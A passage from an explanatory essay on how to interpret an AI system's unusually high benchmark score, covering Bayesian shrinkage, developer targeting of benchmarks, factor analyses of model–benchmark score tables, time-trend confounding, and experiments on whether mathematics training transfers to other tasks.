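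An evaluator is unlikely to be able to tell which is true from scores alone. Malevergne and Sornette knew of no reliable way to estimate tail dependence directly, because extreme observations are so rare. Fitting a standard model doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of model largely determines the answer in advance. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warn more generally against assuming that what is true of correlation in normal-like models also holds for other distributions.

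### When a higher score justifies a smaller update

If scores follow a normal distribution, only about 1 system in 32,000 scores more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. Among the 264 models Epoch AI lists, the expected number of such scores is about 0.008. An evaluator who sees one may be looking at a very rare draw, or the normal distribution may be the wrong model for that system.

*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives everyday examples of the second explanation. An online experiment showing that a website change raised sales by 2%, plus or minus 1%, is persuasive. If it shows a 50% increase with the same margin, someone probably set up the experiment wrong. Similarly, a low price attracts buyers until it is low enough to make them suspicious.

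For an AI benchmark, the suspicious explanation might be targeted effort by the developer. Suppose that

score = g + s

where g is general ability, with a standard normal distribution, and s is the specific component. In 90% of cases the developer has made no special effort on this task, and s has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the other 10% the developer has targeted the task, and s has a standard deviation of 3. (The model lets targeting lower a score as well as raise it, which keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't change the pattern.)

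If the evaluator knew which case applied, the usual shrinkage would give

without targeting: expected g = x / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8x

with targeting: expected g = x / (1 + 9) = 0.1x

The evaluator doesn't know whether targeting occurred, but the score is evidence. At x = 2, the height of the distribution of scores is 0.072 without targeting and 0.103 with it. Weighting these by their prior probabilities of 90% and 10% gives 0.065 and 0.010, so the probability of targeting given the score is about 14%. Expected general ability is 1.6 without targeting and 0.2 with it, so the overall estimate is 0.863 × 1.6 + 0.137 × 0.2, or 1.41.

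At x = 5, the heights are 0.000016 without targeting and 0.036 with it. A score this high almost never happens without targeting, so the probability of targeting is 99.6%. The expected general ability is only 0.51.

| Score x | Probability of targeting | Expected general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 26% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.51 |
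| 10 | almost 100% | 1.00 |

The estimate peaks at around x = 2.5, falls until just below 5, and then rises slowly. A score would have to reach about 15.5 to justify as high an estimate as a score of 2.5. Even at the bottom of this dip, the estimate is above 0, so a score of 5 still raises the estimate of general ability, though by less than a score of 2 does.

At x = 3, the developer is about equally likely to have done nothing special, which would put general ability near 2.4, or to have targeted the task, which would put it near 0.3. The average of 1.40 is less likely than either value. An evaluator with such a forecast should report both possibilities and try to find out which is true.

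The same estimate can be read off the distribution of scores across all systems. Cunningham uses a result called Tweedie's formula, which in this example becomes

expected g = −(slope of log f at x)

where f(x) is the height of that distribution at x. In a bell curve, log f falls more and more steeply, so higher scores mean higher estimates. Where a few stragglers extend far beyond the rest, log f flattens out and the estimate falls. A leaderboard with a few isolated results far above the others is therefore a warning sign. The formula relies on g being normal, though, and nobody can measure the slope well in a region with three or four systems.

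Bayesian statisticians have studied this problem for decades as outlier rejection. Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how it could arise from Bayesian updating. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) recounts that Dawid (1973) gave conditions under which the updated expectation returns to the prior expectation as an observation becomes more extreme, and that O'Hagan (1979) generalized his results. Under those conditions, a sufficiently extreme score barely changes the estimate of general ability.

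O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of results on how Bayesian models handle conflicting information. When two sources conflict, a normal model produces a compromise that may fit neither, while a heavy-tailed model usually gives more weight to one source and wholly or partly discounts the other. They add that the proofs cover much simpler models than statisticians use in practice.

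The example with targeting shows only partial rejection. Its specific component is a mixture of two bell curves, so its tail eventually becomes thin again, and the estimate starts to climb. If the specific component's tail stayed heavy, as in a Student's t distribution, the estimate would keep falling toward 0.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* proves a related result about selecting for high scores when each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, increasingly strict selection eventually yields true values no better than average. Stricter selection keeps improving the true value if the error's tail is thinner than an exponential.

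Readers of that analysis objected that the error and the true value are often not independent. The same objection applies to the example here, which assumes that developers who target a task have systems of average general ability. Targeting may be expensive, so that mostly the richest developers with the best models do it. If the systems in the targeted group have an average general ability of 1 instead of 0, the estimate is 1.52 at x = 2 and 1.41 at x = 5, so most of the drop disappears. The opposite is also possible, because a developer with a mediocre model may have the strongest reason to want one impressive headline.

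### Explaining away

Suppose a pupil gets the top mark in French, and a teacher concludes that the pupil is probably good at history too. Then the teacher learns that the pupil spent the summer in Lyon. The teacher should now be less confident that the pupil is good at history, even though the trip didn't make the pupil any worse at it. The trip accounts for some of the French mark, so the mark is weaker evidence of general ability. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away".

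In the example with targeting, knowing that the developer targeted the task lowers the estimate at x = 2 from 1.41 to 0.20. At x = 5, it lowers the estimate only from 0.51 to 0.50, because the score had already made targeting almost certain.

By contrast, knowing that the developer did not target the task changes the estimate more when the score is higher. It raises the estimate from 1.41 to 1.60 at x = 2, and from 0.51 to 4.00 at x = 5. An extreme result achieved with no special effort is very strong evidence of general ability.

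The evaluator would need excellent evidence to believe that the developer did not target the task. At x = 5, the odds in favor of targeting are about 250 to 1. Suppose the developer says it did nothing special for this task, and developers that did not target the task are ten times as likely to say this as developers that did. The odds fall to about 25 to 1, and the estimate rises only to 0.64. To reach even odds, the evaluator needs evidence that is 250 times as likely without targeting as with it. Access to the training data and records might provide evidence that strong, but a press release won't.

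Targeting affects the estimate of general ability here only because there is a high score to explain. If general ability and targeting are independent, then learning that a developer worked hard on A, without seeing the result, gives no information about the system's general ability. If the developer also worked hard on B, the evaluator should raise the estimate for B directly, regardless of the result on A.

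### Whether AI systems form a population

A correlation describes a group, and it may be unclear what group a new AI system belongs to. AI systems are much further from being a random sample than pupils in a national exam are. A few companies design most of the important ones, many are versions of the same model, and developers copy each other's methods. A system built in a new way may have little in common with the systems used to estimate r.

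Even among existing systems, r depends on which ones the evaluator includes. In the normal model with r = 0.68, the correlation among systems that score above +2 on A is just 0.30, because their A scores are so similar. The expected B for a given A is still 0.68 × A, so using 0.30 in the rule would be wrong. The choice of group can even reverse the sign of r. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader points out that math and verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, correlate positively overall but negatively within a single school, because schools tend to select people with about the same total.

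The relevant correlation also depends on what the evaluator already knows. Suppose newer models are better at everything, and A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with release date. Among models released at the same time, the correlation between A and B would be (0.68 − 0.64) / 0.36, or only 0.11. An evaluator who knows the release date should first use it to predict both scores. Only the part of A's score that the date didn't predict is new information, and in this case it would barely change the estimate for B.

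One reply is that the rule doesn't need a random draw. A forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow even though tomorrow happens only once. Similarly, the evaluator can use the same arithmetic but let r represent how strongly they believe, given everything else they know, that success on A goes with success on B for this particular system.

This answers the mathematical objection, but the evaluator still has to justify the value of r. Someone who believes r is 0.68 gives the system in the first example a 35% chance of exceeding +3 on B, while someone who believes it is 0.3 gives it 3%. Both need evidence from systems that resemble the new one in the ways that matter, including how its developer trained it, because the formula doesn't determine r.

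Evaluators can also check their record. If they write down forecasts for B before each test, they can later see whether the outcomes they gave a 35% chance happened about 35% of the time. This record will mostly cover ordinary scores. There may be no comparable cases for a system at +4, so evaluators should spread the forecast over several possible correlations and allow for the possibility of targeting.

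## Estimating how strongly skills move together

The rule in the last section needs a correlation, which usually comes from a table of scores with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. Researchers have analyzed several such tables since 2023, and nearly all the benchmarks in them correlate positively. How strongly they correlate depends on which models and benchmarks the table includes, so a correlation that suits one question can be badly wrong for another.

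### From correlations to factors

Suppose that across many models, coding scores have a correlation of 0.72 with mathematics and 0.63 with science, and mathematics has a correlation of 0.56 with science. If a single general factor produces all three, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Write a, b and c for the loadings of coding, mathematics and science:

a × b = 0.72

a × c = 0.63

b × c = 0.56

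Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.81, so coding has a loading of 0.9. Mathematics then has a loading of 0.8 and science 0.7.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average about 65%. This average is the share of variance that a factor analysis reports for the general factor.

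Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so testing the one-factor idea requires a fourth benchmark. If a reading test has a correlation of 0.54 with coding, reading's loading should be 0.6. Multiplying that by science's loading of 0.7 predicts a correlation of 0.42 between reading and science. If the actual correlation is 0.70, reading and science share something else, and the researcher may need a second factor. Real correlations are noisy, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that come closest to reproducing all of them.

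Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four tests all correlate with each other at r = 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 62.5% of their variance. In a factor analysis of the same tests, the general factor would account for only 50%, because factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

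Chance alone produces some components, so researchers need a way to decide how many to keep. In parallel analysis, they shuffle each column of the table, which destroys any relationship between the tests, and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than the matching component in, say, 95% of the shuffled tables.

### What the factor studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting the next word, so training that improves one ability may harm another.

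The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small number of AI models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced three similar factors.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face. Many were near-copies, and counting one model twenty times makes a correlation look much more certain than it is. They removed models with similar names and sizes, and some others, which left 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

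The average loading was 0.81, which implies a correlation of about 0.66 between two typical tests. The observed average correlation was higher because some tests overlapped in other ways. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac had expected four distinct abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but a model with four abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible.

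More recent studies also find a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports one across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that a single factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that up to three components are larger than chance would produce.

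The number of factors found depends partly on the tests used. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as reasoning into several narrower skills. It also notes that earlier studies did not systematically check whether their factors would still appear with different tasks or models.

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. The last section's examples use the 0.68 figure. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.98. The median across many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

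A more direct approach is to hide some known scores and try to predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, with a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that was only 23.3% filled. Predictions were best with two factors, and the final method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The median error was 4.83 points when they tested the method on 27 models, using five scores from each model and otherwise only data from before that model's release.

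This is encouraging for an evaluator who has five ordinary scores. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the median error because a few very large errors would have dominated the average. A model that is superhuman at one task and ordinary at the rest could easily produce one of those large errors.

### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Most models have scores on only a few of the available benchmarks, and often not the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ECI compares them anyway. The ECI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then predicts every score with the S-shaped curve from the earlier discussion of ceilings.

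In the ECI, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method is close to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and test difficulties together on one scale. Instead of the answers to individual questions that item response theory uses, the ECI uses whole-benchmark scores, which are available for many more benchmarks.

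Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a steepness of 1. Model P takes only the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we can set at 0. Model Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 2 on the curve. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model R takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 4. P and R have no test in common, but because Q took both, we can place them on the same scale and predict that R would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

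Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusted them all together to reduce the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers fixed it by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0, and set the units by giving it a steepness of 1. The public index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

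The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so the evidence for this is how well the curve predicts scores, not the existence of the ECI. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

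Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general value of 160. Placing a model on the general scale requires scores on at least four benchmarks, so a single superhuman score isn't enough.

### The Claude component

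In the Epoch AI analysis that introduced the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, Greg Burnham examined what remains after removing general capability. Burnham used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

The second component was only about as large as random data might produce. Models ranked high on it if they did relatively well at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively badly at video questions, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-ranking models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

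Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This shouldn't happen in a purely deep world, where a developer can only raise one underlying ability. Burnham treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills.

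Burnham suggests using an uncontaminated benchmark to test whether an unusual skill follows general capability. But people outside the company that trained a model don't know which skills are unusual for it, because they haven't seen its training data.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar second factor in their larger table, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end were Claude models. But those four date from 2024 or 2025, and the mathematics end included two contests from 2026, so the factor may partly separate older models and tests from newer ones.

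Claude's weakness in advanced mathematics did not last. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026, about a year after Burnham's analysis, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. This fits the contingent world if Anthropic worked hard on mathematics in the meantime, and the deep world if general ability rose enough to raise mathematical ability too. Either way, an evaluator who used the old component to predict the new model's mathematical ability would have been badly wrong.

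### What a general factor can mean

A general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recalls an argument Thomson made about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test depends on a random 70 of them. Two tests will share about 49 abilities, so their correlation will be about 49/70, or 0.7. Factor analysis would find a general factor that explains around 70% of the variance.

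In that world, a developer could get an extreme score on task A by greatly improving a few of the small abilities. The score on task B would rise only if task B used the same ones. The correlation of 0.7 describes models that differ in all 100 abilities at once, so it could predict task B poorly for a model that is extreme in only a few.

Model size may also explain much of the general factor. A model's size is its number of parameters, or adjustable values, and bigger models do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor studies borrowed their methods from research on people, who have nothing comparable to model size, so the dominant factor in these studies is often a proxy for size.

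Kearns proposes a model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect the scores, which also contain some measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that ignores measurement error.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using individual questions from the same leaderboard. The structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers, narrowly ahead of one with no general factor. A more flexible version, which let the separate factors correlate, fitted the original data slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, so a close fit to existing data can be misleading.

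In the data, model size was linked to about 40% of the variation in scores. Differences between submitters explained about 9%, more than differences in architecture did. Many of the 4,000 entries were modified versions of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

### The shared time trend

Because newer models are better at almost everything, release date can account for most of the correlation between two skills, as in an example in the last section. It can even account for all of it. Suppose that

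A = trend + own variation in A

B = trend + own variation in B

The trend has a standard deviation of 2 across generations and is constant within each one. Each score's own variation has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of everything else. Each score therefore has a variance of 4 + 1, or 5, of which 4 comes from the shared trend, so the correlation between the two scores across generations is 4/5, or 0.8. Within a single generation, only the independent variation remains, so the correlation is 0.

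Suppose a new model comes from a generation in which the trend is at 4, and it scores 7 on A. An evaluator who uses the correlation across all models will predict 0.8 × 7, or 5.6, on B. The right prediction is 4, the same as for any other model of that generation, because the extra 3 points on A contain no information about B.

But if the evaluator doesn't know the model's generation, 5.6 is the right prediction, because a score of 7 on A is evidence that the model is recent, and recent models do well on B.

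The correlation also depends on how many years of models the table covers. If the trend's standard deviation is 1 instead of 2, the correlation across all models falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and at a standard deviation of 0.5 it falls to 0.2. The correlation falls because the models are closer together in time, not because the skills are less connected.

Epoch AI warns about this in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI also found that the best ECI rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that rate, two years of progress is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

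Krakauer tried to remove the trend over time from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Subtracting the lines lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

All ten correlations stayed positive after the trend was removed, unlike in the example, where no correlation remained. But part of the remaining 0.71 may come from differences in size and developer spending among models released in the same month.

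### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer asked whether models' skills became less closely linked around that time. Krakauer divided models into four periods and used four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

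| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so all skills rose together. Later they began to specialize, for example in long reasoning or tool use.

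That may be true, but four models are too few to show it. If two tests have a correlation of 0.43 across four models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer also shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce. With seven models and four tests, 5% of the shuffled tables had a first component of at least 64%. Large components arise by chance even more often with four models, so the last row is compatible both with no correlation and with a very strong one.

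Krakauer calls the last period's result descriptive and is waiting for more data. The paper relies more on the earlier drop, from 92% to 77% when the analysis includes a fifth benchmark. Each of those periods has only seven models with all five scores, so this evidence is weak too. For a single pair of tests, chance could easily explain the difference between a correlation of 0.90 in eight models and 0.73 in seven.

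Ceiling effects could also have caused a decline. By late 2024, the best models were scoring around 90% or more on several of these benchmarks. When scores are close together, noise makes up more of the differences between them, so correlations fall even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations left after removing the first component were negative, and suggests that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component would produce much of this pattern in any case. If five tests contribute equally to the first component, each model's remaining scores must sum to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. The remaining correlations will average about −0.25 for any data of this kind, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more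 informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Which correlation to use

The right correlation depends on what the evaluator wants to know and what they know already.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A model of unknown age and size scored x on A. How well will it do on B? | The correlation across all models |
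| A model stands out from its contemporaries on A. Will it stand out on B? | The correlation among models of similar age and size |
| A developer's next version is 10 points better on A. How much better will it be on B? | How A and B have changed together between earlier versions |
| A developer trained a model specifically on A. Did that improve B? | An experiment that compares the model with and without the training |

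Evaluators usually know when a developer released a system, so to interpret a narrow superhuman result they generally need the correlation among similar models from the same generation. Researchers most often report the correlation across all models. The correlation within a generation is harder to estimate because each generation has only a few important models and their scores are closer together.

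### Gaps in the table and the choice of benchmarks

The empty cells in these tables follow patterns. Old models have no scores on new benchmarks, and developers stop reporting old benchmarks for new models. Developers also prefer to publish good results. If they leave out task B whenever a strong model does badly on it, the table will be missing models that scored high on A and low on B, and the evaluator will expect too high a score on B. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones.

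Every way of handling the gaps has a drawback. Burnham filled each gap using the five nearest matches in the data. This assumes that a model follows the usual pattern where nobody has tested it, so the method can hide the exceptions that an evaluator of a narrow result is looking for.

The alternative is to use only the models that have taken every test, but few have. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the largest complete block with 13 benchmarks contains six models. Six models can produce at most five components, so it is less impressive that two account for 96% of the block's variance.

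The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the ECI without adding any new information. A table with many mathematics and coding tests will produce a general factor weighted toward those skills. That factor may predict results on a new coding test well but predict poorly for a task unlike anything in the table.

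Results from Haznitrama and colleagues show that a high general factor isn't always enough to predict which version of a task a model can do. Besides analyzing the 10 standard benchmarks, they gave ten models a memory task in which the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one version with images only, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. Across the ten models, scores with images ranged from 0 to 1, while people clustered near the top.

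The most serious problem with applying the published correlations to a narrow superhuman result is that they come mostly from general-purpose models, whose developers tried to improve many skills at once. Ho and colleagues favored models that developers had not heavily optimized for one benchmark, because specialized models would distort the scale. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo can't take most of the tests. The correlations therefore probably overstate how much a high score implies about other skills when the developer worked on only one.

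## Testing whether training on one task improves others

When a developer has worked mainly on task A, the evaluator needs to know how that work affected performance on task B. Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and the evaluator can't determine it from a table of scores.

A correlation between two skills across AI models doesn't show whether training on one improves the other. Suppose five developers with different budgets each spend half their money on mathematics and half on programming. The richest developer's model is the best at both skills and the poorest developer's is the worst at both, so the correlation is close to 1. If the poorest developer then tripled its spending on mathematics alone, its model's programming score could rise, stay the same or fall without contradicting that correlation. The effect of training is just as unclear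 when two skills are correlated because models improve at both over time.

An experiment can settle the question. Researchers take one starting model, train a copy of it on A alone, and test both versions on B:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B before)

The two versions have the same size, age and pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference between them. If training on A raises a broad ability, as in the common-ability picture, the copy trained on A should also improve on B. If the abilities are separate, its performance on B should barely change.

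### Training a model on mathematics alone

Developers often train models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) trained this way. Most of those that did well at mathematics showed no comparable improvement on other tasks. Gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning, across sizes and model families. But the models differed in their data and starting points, and developers who chose RL may have made other good choices.

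The researchers therefore ran a controlled version. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. In the RL version, only the final answer counted toward the reward. The two SFT versions used correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One set of solutions included the larger model's long reasoning and the other did not. The scores are percentages:

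| Test | Before | RL | SFT with reasoning | SFT without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
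| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The RL model and the SFT model with reasoning have almost the same AIME score. An evaluator who knew only those scores would have made the same forecasts for both models, and many would have been badly wrong for one of them. RL raised the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while SFT with reasoning lowered it to 21.9. RL barely changed the score for instruction following, while SFT with reasoning lowered it from 69.2 to 42.3.

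Some of the SFT losses probably reflect changes in how the model answers more than lost knowledge. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 2.3 suggests the model rarely answered in a form the scoring program accepts.

Huan and colleagues also had the trained models write a resignation email, then checked how highly the original model would have ranked each word. The ranking differed for 14 words or word fragments in the RL model's email and for 158 in the SFT model's. The 158 included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which make sense in a long calculation but not in an email.

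### Problems with the Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculate a Transferability Index. They first average the relative gains within each group of tests:

gain of a group = average of (score after − score before) / (score before)

They then divide by the gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × (gain of the other group) / (gain of the mathematics group)

An index of 50 means that performance on the other tests improved half as much as performance in mathematics, in relative terms. If mathematics improved, a negative index means that performance on the other tests got worse on average.

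Both formulas involve division, so a small divisor can give a huge result. On the four tests from GPQA-Diamond to HeadQA, the SFT model without reasoning has an index of +741.5, by far the highest of the three models, although it got worse on two of the tests. The index is so high partly because the model's mathematics gain was only 18%, and partly because the original model scored just 10.7 on ACPBench, so the rise to 69.3 counts as a gain of 548%. Without ACPBench, the index is about −25.

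A small gain in mathematics also makes the index exaggerate losses. On the last four tests in the table, the SFT model with reasoning lost 65% on average and has an index of −41. The SFT model without reasoning lost 45%, but its index of −250 makes it look about six times worse.

The individual scores are also safer to use than the published summaries, some of which are wrong. The RL model's average on the four tests from GPQA-Diamond to HeadQA is 51.0, not the printed 60.0. The printed indices for these tests are 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with reasoning, but the formula gives about 84 and 86, which puts SFT slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, the indices are about 15 for RL and just below zero for SFT, so RL still transfers better, but much less of the mathematics gain carries over than an index of 79.6 indicates.

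### The same training on a different model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same mathematics problems. The training moved the two models' scores in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. The planning score rose from 54.3 to 66.1 for Qwen and fell from 69.3 to 65.0 for Gemma. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7 while Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6. Across all 14 tests, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four.

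A few of these changes are smaller than one point and may be noise. The two models were also at different stages. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been trained to follow instructions, and the mathematics training raised its AIME 2024 score only from 25.9 to 28.4, compared with a rise from 14.3 to 33.1 for Qwen. The difference in their results may therefore be partly due to comparing a raw model with a finished one. If so, Gemma is the better guide to what happens when a developer adds specialized training to an existing product.

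Even for Qwen, the two studies disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that RL lowered the IFEval score from 66.2 to 59.6, whereas Huan and colleagues found almost no change. On ACPBench, the RL models scored 66.1 and 65.4, but the model before RL scored 54.3 in one study and 10.7 in the other. RL therefore appears to add 12 points in one study and 55 in the other, and most of that difference must come from how the researchers tested the model before RL.

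SFT did more damage than RL in this study as well. After SFT, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests and Qwen got worse on ten. But SFT raised Qwen's score on GPQA-Diamond from 42.4 to 56.1, while RL raised it only to 47.3, so RL doesn't always transfer better.

### How a change of strategy can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by splitting a model's answer into two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as using algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. In their account, the original model already has all the strategies, and after RL it picks the rewarded ones more often.

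With a single training problem, the effect on a new problem is

new weight of a strategy = old weight × (growth factor in training)^c

The growth factor is the strategy's share on the training problem after training, divided by its share before. The exponent c measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal representation. If training makes algebra four times as common on the training problem, algebra's weight on the new problem doubles when c is 0.5 and doesn't change when c is 0. The weights of all the strategies are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

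If training continues long enough, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive, and they keep their relative shares. Assume that the model carries out every strategy perfectly. Then

success after training = (starting share of survivors that work) / (starting share of all survivors)

The same training can therefore help one model and hurt another:

| Strategy | Survives training | Works on the new task | First model's starting share | Second model's starting share |
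|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | No | No | 50% | 10% |

Before training, the first model succeeds 40% of the time, using strategies 1 and 3, and the second succeeds 60% of the time. After training, only strategies 1 and 2 remain. The first model's success rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, and the second's falls to 10/40, or 25%. If a task needed only strategy 3, both success rates would drop to zero.

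This account may also explain why SFT is riskier. RL rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, including those the model already tends to use, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the worked examples. A model that imitates a very different teacher can therefore lose a lot. Cheng and colleagues think this may be why Gemma lost more than Qwen when both imitated a Qwen teacher.

To look for such changes, they collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after RL, and had another AI model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three strategies before RL and only one after.

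About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

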